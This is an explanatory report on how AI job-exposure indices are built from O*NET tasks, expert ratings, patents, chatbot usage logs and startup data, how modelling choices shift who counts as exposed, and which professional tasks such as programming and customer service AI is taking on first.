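# Which professional tasks AI automates first, and how well exposure indices predict it

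## What does it mean to say that a job is exposed to AI?

A job's exposure to AI is the degree to which AI systems could speed up or do its tasks. Economists, international bodies and AI companies publish exposure indices that give each occupation a score. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund, the World Economic Forum and the International Labour Organization (ILO) all rely on this approach to describe which workers AI may affect, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) in *Who Counts as Exposed*. The dominant index comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%.

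Many readers mistake exposure figures for forecasts of job loss. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, Alex Imas and a co-author describe how a ranking of occupations by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy spread on social media as such a forecast. Karpathy's site had warned against reading it that way. Imas and the co-author write that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing.

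### A job as a bundle of tasks

Exposure indices treat a job as a bundle of tasks that technology can change, a view labour economists developed to explain how computers affected offices and factories. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) set out the standard model in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*. In this model, a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine, and needs every task done before it has anything to sell. As AI gets better or cheaper, more tasks pass from workers to machines, while lower costs and new tasks create work elsewhere.

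Most researchers take their list of tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has data on 923 occupations, and its newest release contains 18,838 task statements. A support agent appears there as a "customer service representative", an occupation that employed nearly three million Americans in 2022. O\*NET OnLine lists fifteen tasks for it. Agents give customers information by telephone or in person, take orders, cancel accounts, keep records of each contact, adjust bills, refund money and pass on grievances they cannot settle. Some also examine parts that a dealer claims are defective, or order tests to find out why a product failed. The occupation's single exposure score averages over all these tasks, even though a chatbot can plausibly handle a billing query from start to finish, while examining a part requires someone to have it in hand.

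The terms below keep the same meaning throughout.

| Term | Meaning | In the support agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One activity within a job | Answering a billing query |
| Exposure | The degree to which AI could speed up or do an occupation's tasks | An AI system could cut the time for the query by half or more, with an equally good answer |
| Adoption | Actual use of AI by workers or firms for a task | The call centre has put such a system to work on its billing queries |
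| Automation | AI does the task in the worker's place | The customer gets the answer from a chatbot and no agent sees the query |
| Augmentation | AI helps the worker do the task | The agent takes the call while software finds the tariff and suggests a reply |
| Displacement | A fall in employment or hiring for some kind of work that AI causes | The centre employs or recruits fewer agents than it would have without AI |

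Eloundou and colleagues set the threshold for exposure at halving the time a task takes, and Mouchel and colleagues keep it. Others use the term more loosely. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) criticizes the fact that some authors use "exposure" to mean the risk of automation, others the potential for augmentation, and others any potential for change, while policymakers often treat the three as interchangeable.

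Whether a task counts as automated or augmented depends on how people use the tool. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which classifies conversations with Claude, counts delegating a complete task as automation, and learning or going back and forth with the model as augmentation. Augmentation can also reduce employment. If software lets each agent close twice as many queries, a customer-service centre with a fixed number of queries needs half as many agents, even though the software augments the work of those who remain.

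### From a score to a lost job

Exposure leads to displacement only if several things happen in turn. AI must be able to do the task. A firm must adopt it and then need fewer hours of work per unit of output. Demand for that output must not grow enough to offset the saving, and the firm must then hire less or dismiss people. An exposure index measures little beyond the first step, whether AI can do the task.

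Exposure measures only whether AI could do a job's current tasks as someone once wrote them down. The ILO brief mentions the mechanics who repaired typewriters. An index of the period could fairly have scored their work as safe, since nobody built a robot to align the keys, but word processors replaced the typewriters themselves.

Adoption can lag far behind capability. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, but when Anthropic compared those ratings with its own usage data in 2026, it had not seen anyone use Claude for this task. Legal limits, missing software, the need for a human check and customers' preferences can all hold a firm back. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report from OpenAI, judges that AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of a virtual customer service representative, but adds that many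 people still prefer to speak to a person. Wages also matter, and most indices leave them out. Philippine contact centres and back offices take in about $20,100 of revenue per worker a year, according to IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026). That is half of what a typical American support agent earns in wages alone, so an AI system that pays for itself in the United States may not do so in the Philippines. Some newer indices, including Anthropic's, add records of actual use, but only of one company's products.

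If a call centre with 100 agents adopts AI, exposed tasks fill 60% of the agents' time, and AI halves the time those tasks take, then hours per query fall by 30% and 70 agents can do the work of 100. This calculation, like the usual way of computing an occupation's exposure score, adds up tasks as if they were independent. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which collects the objections to this approach, two occupations with the same average exposure can fare quite differently when tasks form a chain or when one poorly done step spoils the whole result.

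Imas's essay explains the second case with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, and quality is proportional to the time spent. If AI takes over two of a job's four equal tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other two and does them twice as well, which multiplies output by four. Output therefore stays the same if AI does its two tasks half as well as the worker did, and rises if AI does them better than that. An index would rate this job as 50% exposed, but the worker may well end up with higher pay.

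In the model, jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. Putting AI into an organisation is expensive, and the expense is easiest to justify when AI takes over the last remaining task and the employer no longer has to pay the wage. Imas and the co-author therefore worry more about long-haul truck drivers, whose exposure scores are moderate, than about management consultants. A commenter on their essay added that workers in many-task jobs may grow steadily more valuable until only one task is left, and then lose their jobs all at once.

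Whether the call centre keeps the 30 agents it no longer needs for its present workload depends on demand. It would have to handle 43% more queries to keep all 100 agents busy. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If wages are the only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients, employment changes by a factor of 0.7 raised to the power 1 − ε. The centre then needs about 84 agents if ε is 0.5, 100 if it is 1, and about 120 if it is 1.5.

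Those assumptions are generous. If a firm keeps the saving instead of cutting its prices, its clients have no reason to buy more. The saving may also be small because the AI is only marginally better than the worker, which economists call "so-so automation". And AI may do the new work too. In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation in which AI workers compete with people for jobs, unemployment still rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5. It rose by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4, and the change was indistinguishable from zero at 8.

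Exposure scores can't be used to predict how much demand for an occupation's output would grow if its price fell. Richmond had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model estimate, for each occupation, how much more output people would buy after a 10% price cut, and found almost no correlation between those estimates and exposure. A language model's guesses about elasticity are rough evidence, but they broadly agree with the few published estimates available for comparison. The result is also unsurprising, because how difficult a task is for AI doesn't determine how much more of it customers want.

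A firm that needs fewer people can lay off workers or not replace those who leave. Human resources executives report seeing AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In the simulation, at an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs lost and layoffs for 8.6. Employers can also rewrite the job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that scores for whole occupations cannot capture this, because the job title stays the same while the job's content changes.

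The ILO brief says that exposure measures "cannot be interpreted as predictions of job displacement". It advises governments to treat them as early warnings that the content of a job is likely to change, and to read them alongside labour force surveys and data on workplace adoption. Economists at the AI companies agree that exposure alone is not a forecast of job losses. Richmond calls it "too blunt" and combines it with estimates of demand and of how much the work needs a human. By this measure, 18% of US jobs face a relatively high risk of automation in the short term, 24% may shrink as their tasks are reorganised, 12% could grow and 46% will probably see less change. Richmond does not present these groups as forecasts.

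The scores are still informative. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied AI in American firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. How far this finding extends to whole occupations and to current AI has to be tested with data, and some industries are better suited to that than others.

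### Three industries that sell exposed work

Business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, also called business process management firms, run call centres, claims handling, payroll and other back-office work for client companies. They typically charge by the hour or by the "seat" (one staffed workstation), and sometimes by the call or claim. The Philippines is the second-largest supplier of outsourced IT and business services, after India. IBPAP, the industry's association there, counted 1.89 million workers in 2025, of whom 1.68 million worked in contact centres and business process services. North American clients account for 65 to 70% of the business. AMRO, a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, attributes 89% of the industry's jobs in 2024 to contact centres. That figure very likely includes back offices, because contact centres and business process services together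 had the same share in IBPAP's 2025 count.

IT services firms, such as India's Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, build, test, run and maintain software and systems for clients. They charge by the hour, agree a fixed price for a project, or take a regular fee for maintaining a system. Profits depend heavily on the share of staff time that clients pay for and on the ratio of lower-paid juniors to higher-paid seniors, known as the pyramid. ICRA, an Indian credit rating agency, estimates that 80 to 90% of the Indian industry's revenue comes from the US and Europe. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates revenue in the year to March 2026 at $149 billion for IT services and $59 billion for business process management, but does not split the workforce between them. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026)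 puts their combined workforce at roughly 5.4 million. Outlook Business, citing Nasscom, reports 5.95 million workers for the entire technology industry, including hardware and software products. In the Philippines, IT and digital services employ about 190,000 people.

Consulting firms such as McKinsey sell advice to managers. Their work includes research, data analysis, slide decks, interviews and a lot of persuasion. Clients usually pay by the project, and the price depends on the team's size and seniority and the number of weeks. Neither Nasscom nor IBPAP lists management consulting as a segment, so there is no figure for India or the Philippines to compare with those for other segments. Consulting is also hard to separate from other services. Accenture, for example, sells consulting, IT services and outsourcing, often to the same client.

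All three industries sell work that scores high on exposure indices. Using the measure of Eloundou and colleagues, Anthropic calculates that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Business and financial occupations, which include management consultants, come out near the top when the ILO averages several indices. Most of the work also reaches the client by screen or telephone, so automating it doesn't face the physical obstacles that protect nurses and plumbers. Changes in employment can also be measured, because listed companies report their headcounts every year. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* compiles figures for 13 Indian firms going back to 2010.

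The test has several weaknesses. O\*NET describes American jobs, and a support agent in Manila may do a different mix of tasks from one in Ohio. Company headcounts combine programmers with payroll clerks. Demand from the US and Europe has slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, which can hold down hiring in Bengaluru. Outsourcing can also hide displacement. If an American bank closes a call centre, gives half the work to a chatbot and moves the other half to the Philippines, Philippine headcount still rises.

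## How are exposure indices built?

To build an exposure index, researchers judge how far a description of what AI can do overlaps with a description of what workers do, then reduce the result to one number per occupation. The description of the work nearly always comes from O\*NET. For the description of AI, researchers have used experts' ratings of progress, patents, a written test applied to each task, logs of chatbot use and, most recently, the products of startups.

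Several of these indices date from before 2025 and describe AI systems that are long out of date, but they still matter because today's measures grew out of them or contain their scores. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects American employment ten years ahead. To identify occupations where AI might change these projections, BLS first used scores that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, and later updated them with scores from the 2023 index by Eloundou and colleagues. In August 2026 the bureau published its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combine several measures, including a score that Microsoft researchers calculate from chatbot logs. According to the news site TechInformed, the bureau warns that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation and do not forecast employment, wages or adoption.

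### Abilities and patents

According to the ILO brief, Felten, Raj and Seamans start from the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, assessed progress in areas of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online jobs, judged how closely each area relates to each ability. The three researchers combined these ratings into a score for each ability, then averaged the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that O\*NET rates as more important. Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026) say in *Follow the money* that the index is becoming a standard in the literature, and compare their own with it.

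An ability index does not account for tasks. A judge and a legal researcher both need written comprehension and deductive reasoning, so they tend to get similar scores, although few people would let AI sentence defendants. According to the ILO brief, experts may be too optimistic about AI, and the crowd's ratings may oversimplify what a job requires.

Researchers still use this approach. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, rate AI at 0.95 out of 1 for written comprehension, 0.10 for manual dexterity and zero for static strength. Their index is meant for AI agents, which carry out a whole sequence of steps on their own. They score each task by multiplying its importance, AI's capability, the degree to which an agent could finish it without handing over to a person, and the speed of adoption in the region. They lower the third factor when a task description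 contains certain keywords. "Negotiate" lowers it by 25%, but "Consult with clients after sales or contract signings to resolve problems" is not marked down because it contains none of the keywords.

Gupta and Kumar assume a curve for the adoption factor, with parameters they chose, informed by patent, investment and survey figures. For San Francisco, the curve gives about 0.60 in 2025 and 0.91 in 2030. A job whose other factors multiply to 0.5 would therefore rise from 0.30 to 0.46, crossing their moderate-risk threshold of 0.35, even if AI's capabilities stayed the same. Their finding that 93.2% of the occupations they studied will cross that threshold in San Francisco by 2030 depends heavily on the assumed curve.

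Michael Webb's 2020 index uses patents instead of expert opinion. Webb identified AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. Occupations with more overlap count as more exposed. For example, a patent for a system that classifies documents would yield the pair "classify, document" and raise the score of clerks who classify documents.

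Anyone can retrace these steps, but matching words misses tasks that patents describe differently. Later researchers have therefore used language models to compare patents with tasks. These models capture meaning better but make it harder to see why a task scored high. Patents themselves are a poor record of recent AI, because many patented inventions never reach the market and companies seldom patent software. Fenoaltea and colleagues also point to the delay before a filed patent appears in the databases.

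The choice of method affects which workers look exposed. The ILO brief correlates exposure scores with wages across occupations. The correlation is −0.56 for an index that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne built in the 2010s from experts' views on whole occupations, so low-paid jobs looked most at risk. It is 0.27 for Webb's index, 0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' and 0.54 for Felten and colleagues'. Part of this shift reflects a change in the technology, since Frey and Osborne's experts expected creative and analytical work to stay beyond automation. But the last three indices are all meant to measure exposure to AI, and their correlations with wages still differ by up to a factor of two.

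### A test for every task

Most current indices draw at least partly on a test by Eloundou and colleagues. For each O\*NET task, they judged whether a large language model could halve the time needed at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. They used the answer to put the task in one of four classes, each with its own credit, β. The call-centre examples below are illustrations, not published ratings.

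| Class | Test | Credit β | Example from a call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI does not halve the time, or makes the result worse | 0 | Examining a returned part |
| E1 | A chatbot alone halves the time | 1 | Rewriting a standard letter to customers |
| E2 | Further software, built on top of the model, could halve the time | δ | Answering a billing query that requires the customer's account data |
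| E3 | The ability to process images could halve the time | δ | Copying details from scanned claim forms |

Eloundou and colleagues set δ, the credit for exposure through further software (E2) and image tools (E3), at 0.5, because someone still has to invest in the additional software. Their widely quoted finding that 19% of US workers could see half or more of their tasks affected uses this value. They also published a lower bound, with δ at 0, and an upper bound, with δ at 1. By their human raters' labels, the share of workers is 3% at the lower bound, which counts only a chatbot's unaided abilities, and 49% at the upper bound, which counts E2 and E3 in full.

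Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 applied the test. The human raters were the researchers and contractors with experience reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which different occupations share, without knowing which occupation they were rating. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both cashing cheques in a casino, which involves a counter and a customer, and emailing confirmation of an online order, which involves only a computer. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation.

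Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on the E1 label for 80.8% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each gave the label to about one task in seven. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted alike, so they largely agreed on which tasks AI could speed up, but much less on whether a chatbot could do so unaided. Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of these differences. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the halving threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters could easily interpret it.

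The ILO's index extends this approach to the tasks in the international classification of occupations, which makes it more suitable than an O\*NET index for countries such as India and the Philippines. Its first version, from 2023, relied mainly on GPT-4. The 2025 version combines a model's predictions with a survey of workers and a review by experts. Workers know what their tasks involve, but the ILO brief notes that they often misjudge the technology, out of fear or unfamiliarity. A model's predictions may overstate what it can do, and they are based only on text about workplaces.

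### One number per occupation

To get from tasks to an occupation, researchers take a weighted average of the credits:

occupation score = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × β)

Suppose a job is 40% E1 work, 40% E2 work and 20% E0 work. The table shows what each part adds to the score.

| Work | Share of time | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
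| E2 | 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| E0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Occupation score** | | **0.40** | **0.60** | **0.80** |

All three scores describe the same job and the same AI. Many studies count the workers in occupations that score above 0.5, and this job exceeds that threshold when δ is above 0.25. A small change in δ can therefore move everyone in an occupation into or out of the exposed group.

A job's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted, and O\*NET doesn't record how many hours a worker spends on each one. Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the job above had five tasks, two in E1, two in E2 and one in E0, and only the E1 tasks were core, it would score 0.71 at a δ of 0.5 instead of 0.60. Mouchel and colleagues use time estimates derived from O\*NET's surveys, which ask workers how often they do each task.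 Anthropic had Claude estimate the time.

### Records of actual use

The indices described so far estimate what AI could do. Two AI companies have added evidence of what people do with it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built Anthropic's index, observed exposure, from O\*NET, records of Claude usage and the 2023 ratings. A task counts only if it passes two tests. It must appear at least 100 times in work-related usage, which is about 0.0025% of traffic, and it must have a β of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. Tasks that pass receive a weight between 0.5 and 1, depending on how people use Claude for them:

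observed exposure of a task = (1 if it has at least 100 uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if β is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation weight

automation weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated conversations + API requests) ÷ (all work conversations + API requests)

API requests come from firms' own software, which calls Claude without anyone typing into a chat window. Anthropic treats all of them as automation. If a task appears in 100 API requests and 300 work conversations, and 100 of those conversations delegate it entirely to Claude, its automation weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 200 ÷ 400, or 0.75. If the E1 tasks in the job above all have this weight and the E2 tasks fail the usage test, the job's observed exposure is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, half of its score at a δ of 0.5.

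E2 tasks just pass the second test because the 2023 ratings give them exactly 0.5, and they then count as much as E1 tasks. If firms began to use Claude for the E2 work in the same way, the job's observed exposure would double to 0.60.

Because of the second test, judgments from 2023 also limit what a 2026 index can measure. About 3% of the Claude usage that Massenkoff and McCrory examined doesn't count because it involved tasks with a β of 0. The test may filter out conversations that the software matched to the wrong task, but it also excludes tasks that raters in 2023 underestimated. Only 1,354 of 17,992 distinct tasks have an observed exposure above zero. A zero due to the first test may mean that Claude can't do the task, that firms have been slow to adopt Claude, or that workers use another company's product.

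Microsoft's index, the AI applicability score, relies less on earlier ratings. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed about 100,000 conversations that Americans held with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. They used a second sample of the same size, in which users had clicked a thumbs up or down, to check how well the chatbot had done. GPT-4o matched the conversations to 332 broad work activities that many occupations share, rather than to the tasks of particular occupations. It gave each conversation one set of labels for the user's goal and another for the chatbot's action. If someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's activity is resolving computer problems, while the chatbot's is advising others on technology. The two sets had no activities in common in 40% of conversations.

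For every activity in an occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues multiply four factors, and then they add up the products:

applicability = sum over activities of (1 if at least 0.05% of usage, otherwise 0) × completion rate × scope × importance

Completion is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished what the user wanted, as judged by a language model. Scope is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up 30% of an occupation by importance, the chatbot completes it 80% of the time, and its scope is sufficient in half of the conversations, the activity adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the score. Because the formula multiplies several fractions, even the highest-scoring groups of occupations reach only 0.38. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score separately for goals and actions and average the two.

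A high score for chatbot actions suggests that workers could hand tasks over to AI, while a high score for user goals suggests that AI would help them with work they continue to do. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against inferring job losses from the first or rising pay from the second. Cash machines, for example, took over a central task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose because banks opened more branches.

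The score is best used for comparing occupations with each other. Tomlinson and colleagues picked the 0.05% threshold because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered. A different threshold would change every score but hardly change the order of occupations. Matching conversations to activities is also difficult. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human labellers reached about 0.51 with one another and about 0.40 with the software. The conversations date from 2024, when chatbots could do much less than today's agents. The score's correlation with wages is only 0.13, far weaker than that of most earlier AI indices, though part of the difference may be because the earlier work did not weight occupations by their number of workers.

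### What startups sell

Fenoaltea and colleagues base their AI Startup Exposure index on what investors think firms will buy, using the AI startups funded by Y Combinator, an American investor and training programme for young companies. They use Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to check whether each startup's product matches O\*NET's short description of each occupation. An occupation's score is the number of matching startups, rescaled so that occupations can be compared. The researchers chose the short descriptions over the task lists because they wanted to know which jobs startups are targeting, not which tasks AI could automate.

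General office clerks score highest, while judges, paediatric surgeons and athletes are near the bottom. Many jobs that require a master's degree and long experience score high on Felten and colleagues' ability index but lower on this one. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute this partly to the responsibility such jobs involve and to ethical limits on handing decisions to software. That is plausible for judges, but for other jobs the market may be too small or too hard to enter.

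A startup has to convince investors that someone will pay for its product, a test that indices of technical ability don't include. Y Combinator accepts at most about 1% of applicants, and all the companies in the sample have raised at least $500,000. But a count of startups also depends on investors' tastes. Twenty companies with nearly identical tools for office clerks each raise the score, even if one product would do the job, while a feature that Microsoft adds to its office software doesn't raise it at all. The results were similar with European startups and with GPT-4o, but neither check addresses this problem. Fenoaltea and colleagues do not present the index as a measure or forecast of adoption.

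### How the choices decide who counts as exposed

In November 2026 Mouchel and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in O\*NET using an updated version of the 2023 test. The models had to imagine an agent that browses the web, fills in forms and works in ordinary office software with the worker's own login, rather than a chatbot limited to short texts. A task was rated E2 only if it needed more than this agent has, such as deeper access to a company's internal systems.

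Mouchel and colleagues varied the context they gave the models and the way they combined the seven ratings. In one version, the models received each task with up to five passages from news articles and research, six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often people meet face to face, and an instruction to split the task into steps and judge it by the steps that take up most of the time. In the other version, they received only the task and a description of the occupation. The researchers combined the ratings as either a simple average or a weighted one, choosing the weights to bring the result as close as possible to Anthropic's observed exposure, a step they call calibration.

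Changing δ had the most striking effect. The table shows how many millions of American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The benchmark is GPT-4's ratings from 2023, and both new indices use context.

| δ | 2023 benchmark | New index, simple average | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
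| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated index counts 6 million fewer exposed workers than the benchmark at the usual δ of 0.5, but 6 million more at 0.25. The difference reverses because the benchmark rises much faster as δ increases. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the E2 and E3 classes in 2023, whereas the seven models, when given context, put only 12 to 24% there. Six of the seven also rated more tasks as E1 than GPT-4 had. The two indices' rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.92 at a δ of 0.5 or more, but only 0.54 at a δ of 0.

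Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value of δ, because it expresses how much a possible but unrealised speed-up should count today. That holds for a national index, but a single firm can often determine the right value for itself. One of their examples of E2 is software that suggests replies to customer service agents while it retrieves the customer's account. A call centre that has installed such a tool can give the work full credit, while one that cannot connect AI to its customer records has little reason to give it any. A national index has to apply one value to both, so call centres are among the workplaces where the choice of δ matters most.

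At a δ of 0.5, adding context cut the number of workers above the threshold from 69.0 million to 39.0 million with the simple average, and from 49.9 million to 30.1 million with the calibrated index. The instruction to judge a task by its most time-consuming steps probably explains part of the drop, since AI can draft a building inspector's report but can't walk around the site. Mouchel and colleagues added or removed the passages, the facts and the instruction together, so the experiment can't isolate the instruction's effect.

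Calibration also lowered the count, for a reason that has little to do with AI's abilities. Observed exposure is zero for 92% of the tasks used in the fit, so the weights that match it best favour whichever model gives the lowest ratings. That model, Alibaba's Qwen3, received just over half of the total weight, and two of the seven models received none. The weights also depended on the sample. Qwen3's share rose from 50% to 63% as the researchers kept fewer tasks with recorded usage, and fell to 3% when they balanced used and unused tasks.

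These changes lower some occupations' scores and raise others'. Court reporters fall from 0.96 in the benchmark to 0.21 in the calibrated index, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89, and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Legal support workers, the group that includes paralegals, have a Microsoft score of only 0.06, the same as construction workers' helpers. The two scales are not comparable point by point, but paralegals rank near the top of the calibrated index and their group ranks near the bottom of Microsoft's, perhaps because few people used a free chatbot for legal work in 2024.

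Higher-paid workers make up more of the exposed group in the calibrated index than in the benchmark. Among the lowest-paid fifth of American workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% in the benchmark to 0.5% in the calibrated index, while among the highest-paid fifth it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. A government that used the calibrated index to decide who should receive retraining would direct more of the money to well-paid office workers. Calibration contributes proportionally more to this shift than context does, and calibration may partly reflect who uses Claude.

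No one has checked the new ratings against the judgment of people who do the jobs, and the models that produced them are much smaller than the systems they assessed. Comparisons with the benchmark also do not separate the effects of new models, a new test and new instructions. The calibrated index puts 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude usage in E0, compared with 12% for the simple average. Many of these tasks combine paperwork with in-person work, such as documenting patients' histories in critical care, and people can use AI for them without halving the time they take. Mouchel and colleagues published both versions and recommend the simple average for measuring what AI can do rather than where people have adopted it.

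## Which professional tasks is AI taking on first?

Programming ranks first in records of AI use, followed by answering customers' questions and data entry. In March 2026 Anthropic calculated that Claude covered about 75% of a computer programmer's work, 70% of a customer service representative's and 67% of a data entry keyer's. Coverage for market research analysts was also above 60%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. 30% of American workers had no coverage, including cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

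These percentages are observed exposure scores, which count a task as covered whether it appears 100 times in the sample or a million. The programmers' 75% means that use has spread across most of the job's tasks, but it doesn't measure how many working hours Claude has taken over or saved.

Programmers are also an exception within their own field. Claude covers 33% of the work of computer and mathematical occupations, although language models could speed up 94% of it. Part of the reason for this gap is that people start with the easiest tasks. Tasks that people could do twice as fast with a chatbot alone account for 68% of Claude usage, although raters in 2023 thought only about one task in seven was of this kind. Tasks that need further software built around the model account for 29%.

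In Microsoft's Copilot data from 2024, by contrast, Tomlinson and colleagues found that people most often wanted help with gathering information and writing, and that the chatbot mostly supplied information, wrote, taught and advised. Computing, office and sales occupations scored highest, so customer service ranks high in both companies' data. Programming's lead is less certain, because Claude is especially popular with programmers, while a free general chatbot attracts a broader public.

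### Chat windows, agents and company software

Anthropic's newest usage figures are in the June 2026 release of its Economic Index. Anthropic classed about 35% of weekday conversations and just under half of weekend conversations as personal in its chat window and in Cowork, a tool that works through longer tasks by itself. The personal share is lower in Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and in API requests from firms' own software.

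Documents and reports make up 20% of work conversations in chat and Cowork, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, and analyses and summaries 6%. The outputs most often requested for work rather than private use are database queries (82% of conversations requesting them are for work), blog posts and articles (81%), and marketing content (80%). Translation is split almost evenly between work and private life. Code and other technical output account for only about a sixth of conversations in chat and Cowork, probably because programmers can use Claude Code instead.

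How much of a task people hand over to AI depends a good deal on the product they use. The typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt, though the requests are similar. Anthropic had a classifier rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, by an average of 0.37 points. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code also runs on stronger models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet.

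A task can score low on this scale even when Claude does all the work. Translations, for example, score low because the source text determines most of the answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many acceptable designs.

Anthropic counts all business use through its API as automation, and it increasingly sees the main tasks of customer service representatives there. A firm that connects Claude to its help desk can have it answer thousands of queries without an employee opening a conversation. Anthropic's rule probably overstates automation somewhat, because an API request can also come from software that drafts a reply for a human agent to edit.

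People tend to stay involved when they use AI for better-paid work. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and sorted them into three groups by wage. A typical conversation in the top group used about twice as much computing as one in the bottom group, with Claude writing 1.34 times as much per turn and users taking 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of augmentation, but longer exchanges could also mean that Claude makes more mistakes on harder work and needs correcting.

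### What workers report

In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. About 9,700 people answered, and the company linked their answers to samples of their Claude sessions. People in occupations with high observed exposure reported high shares, which supports the ranking. Reported shares were higher than observed exposure in the same occupations and lower than the 2023 estimates of what is feasible, roughly as one would expect if observed exposure misses some use and the feasibility estimates overstate it.

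The survey covers only fairly regular Claude users, because Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. About 30% of respondents work in computing, against 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. A survey that included people who don't use AI would very likely find lower shares, especially in offices that forbid it or haven't bought it. The answers are therefore better evidence of the order in which AI takes on tasks than of how many workers have handed tasks to it.

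Managers show how an occupation can use AI heavily without giving up its central work. They make up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involve management tasks, so managers evidently use Claude for other work, such as reports or spreadsheets. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often cited judgment and knowledge of the situation. Respondents, particularly those with at least 15 years' experience, also mentioned building trust and managing people. Experienced respondents' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI can do were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year of work.

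People in high-income countries also put it about 10 points lower than people elsewhere. Anthropic had earlier found that users in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. This suggests that work outsourced to India or the Philippines may be easier to delegate to AI than an index of American jobs implies. But regular Claude users there may not be typical of their colleagues.

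### How good is the work?

Heavy use does not prove that AI does a task well. In Anthropic's survey, 69% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their work, but people are poor judges of their own output. Several organisations have tested models on professional tasks and graded the results.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results that relates the chance of success on a task to how long the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model's horizon is two hours, METR expects it to complete half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually needs much less time than a person.

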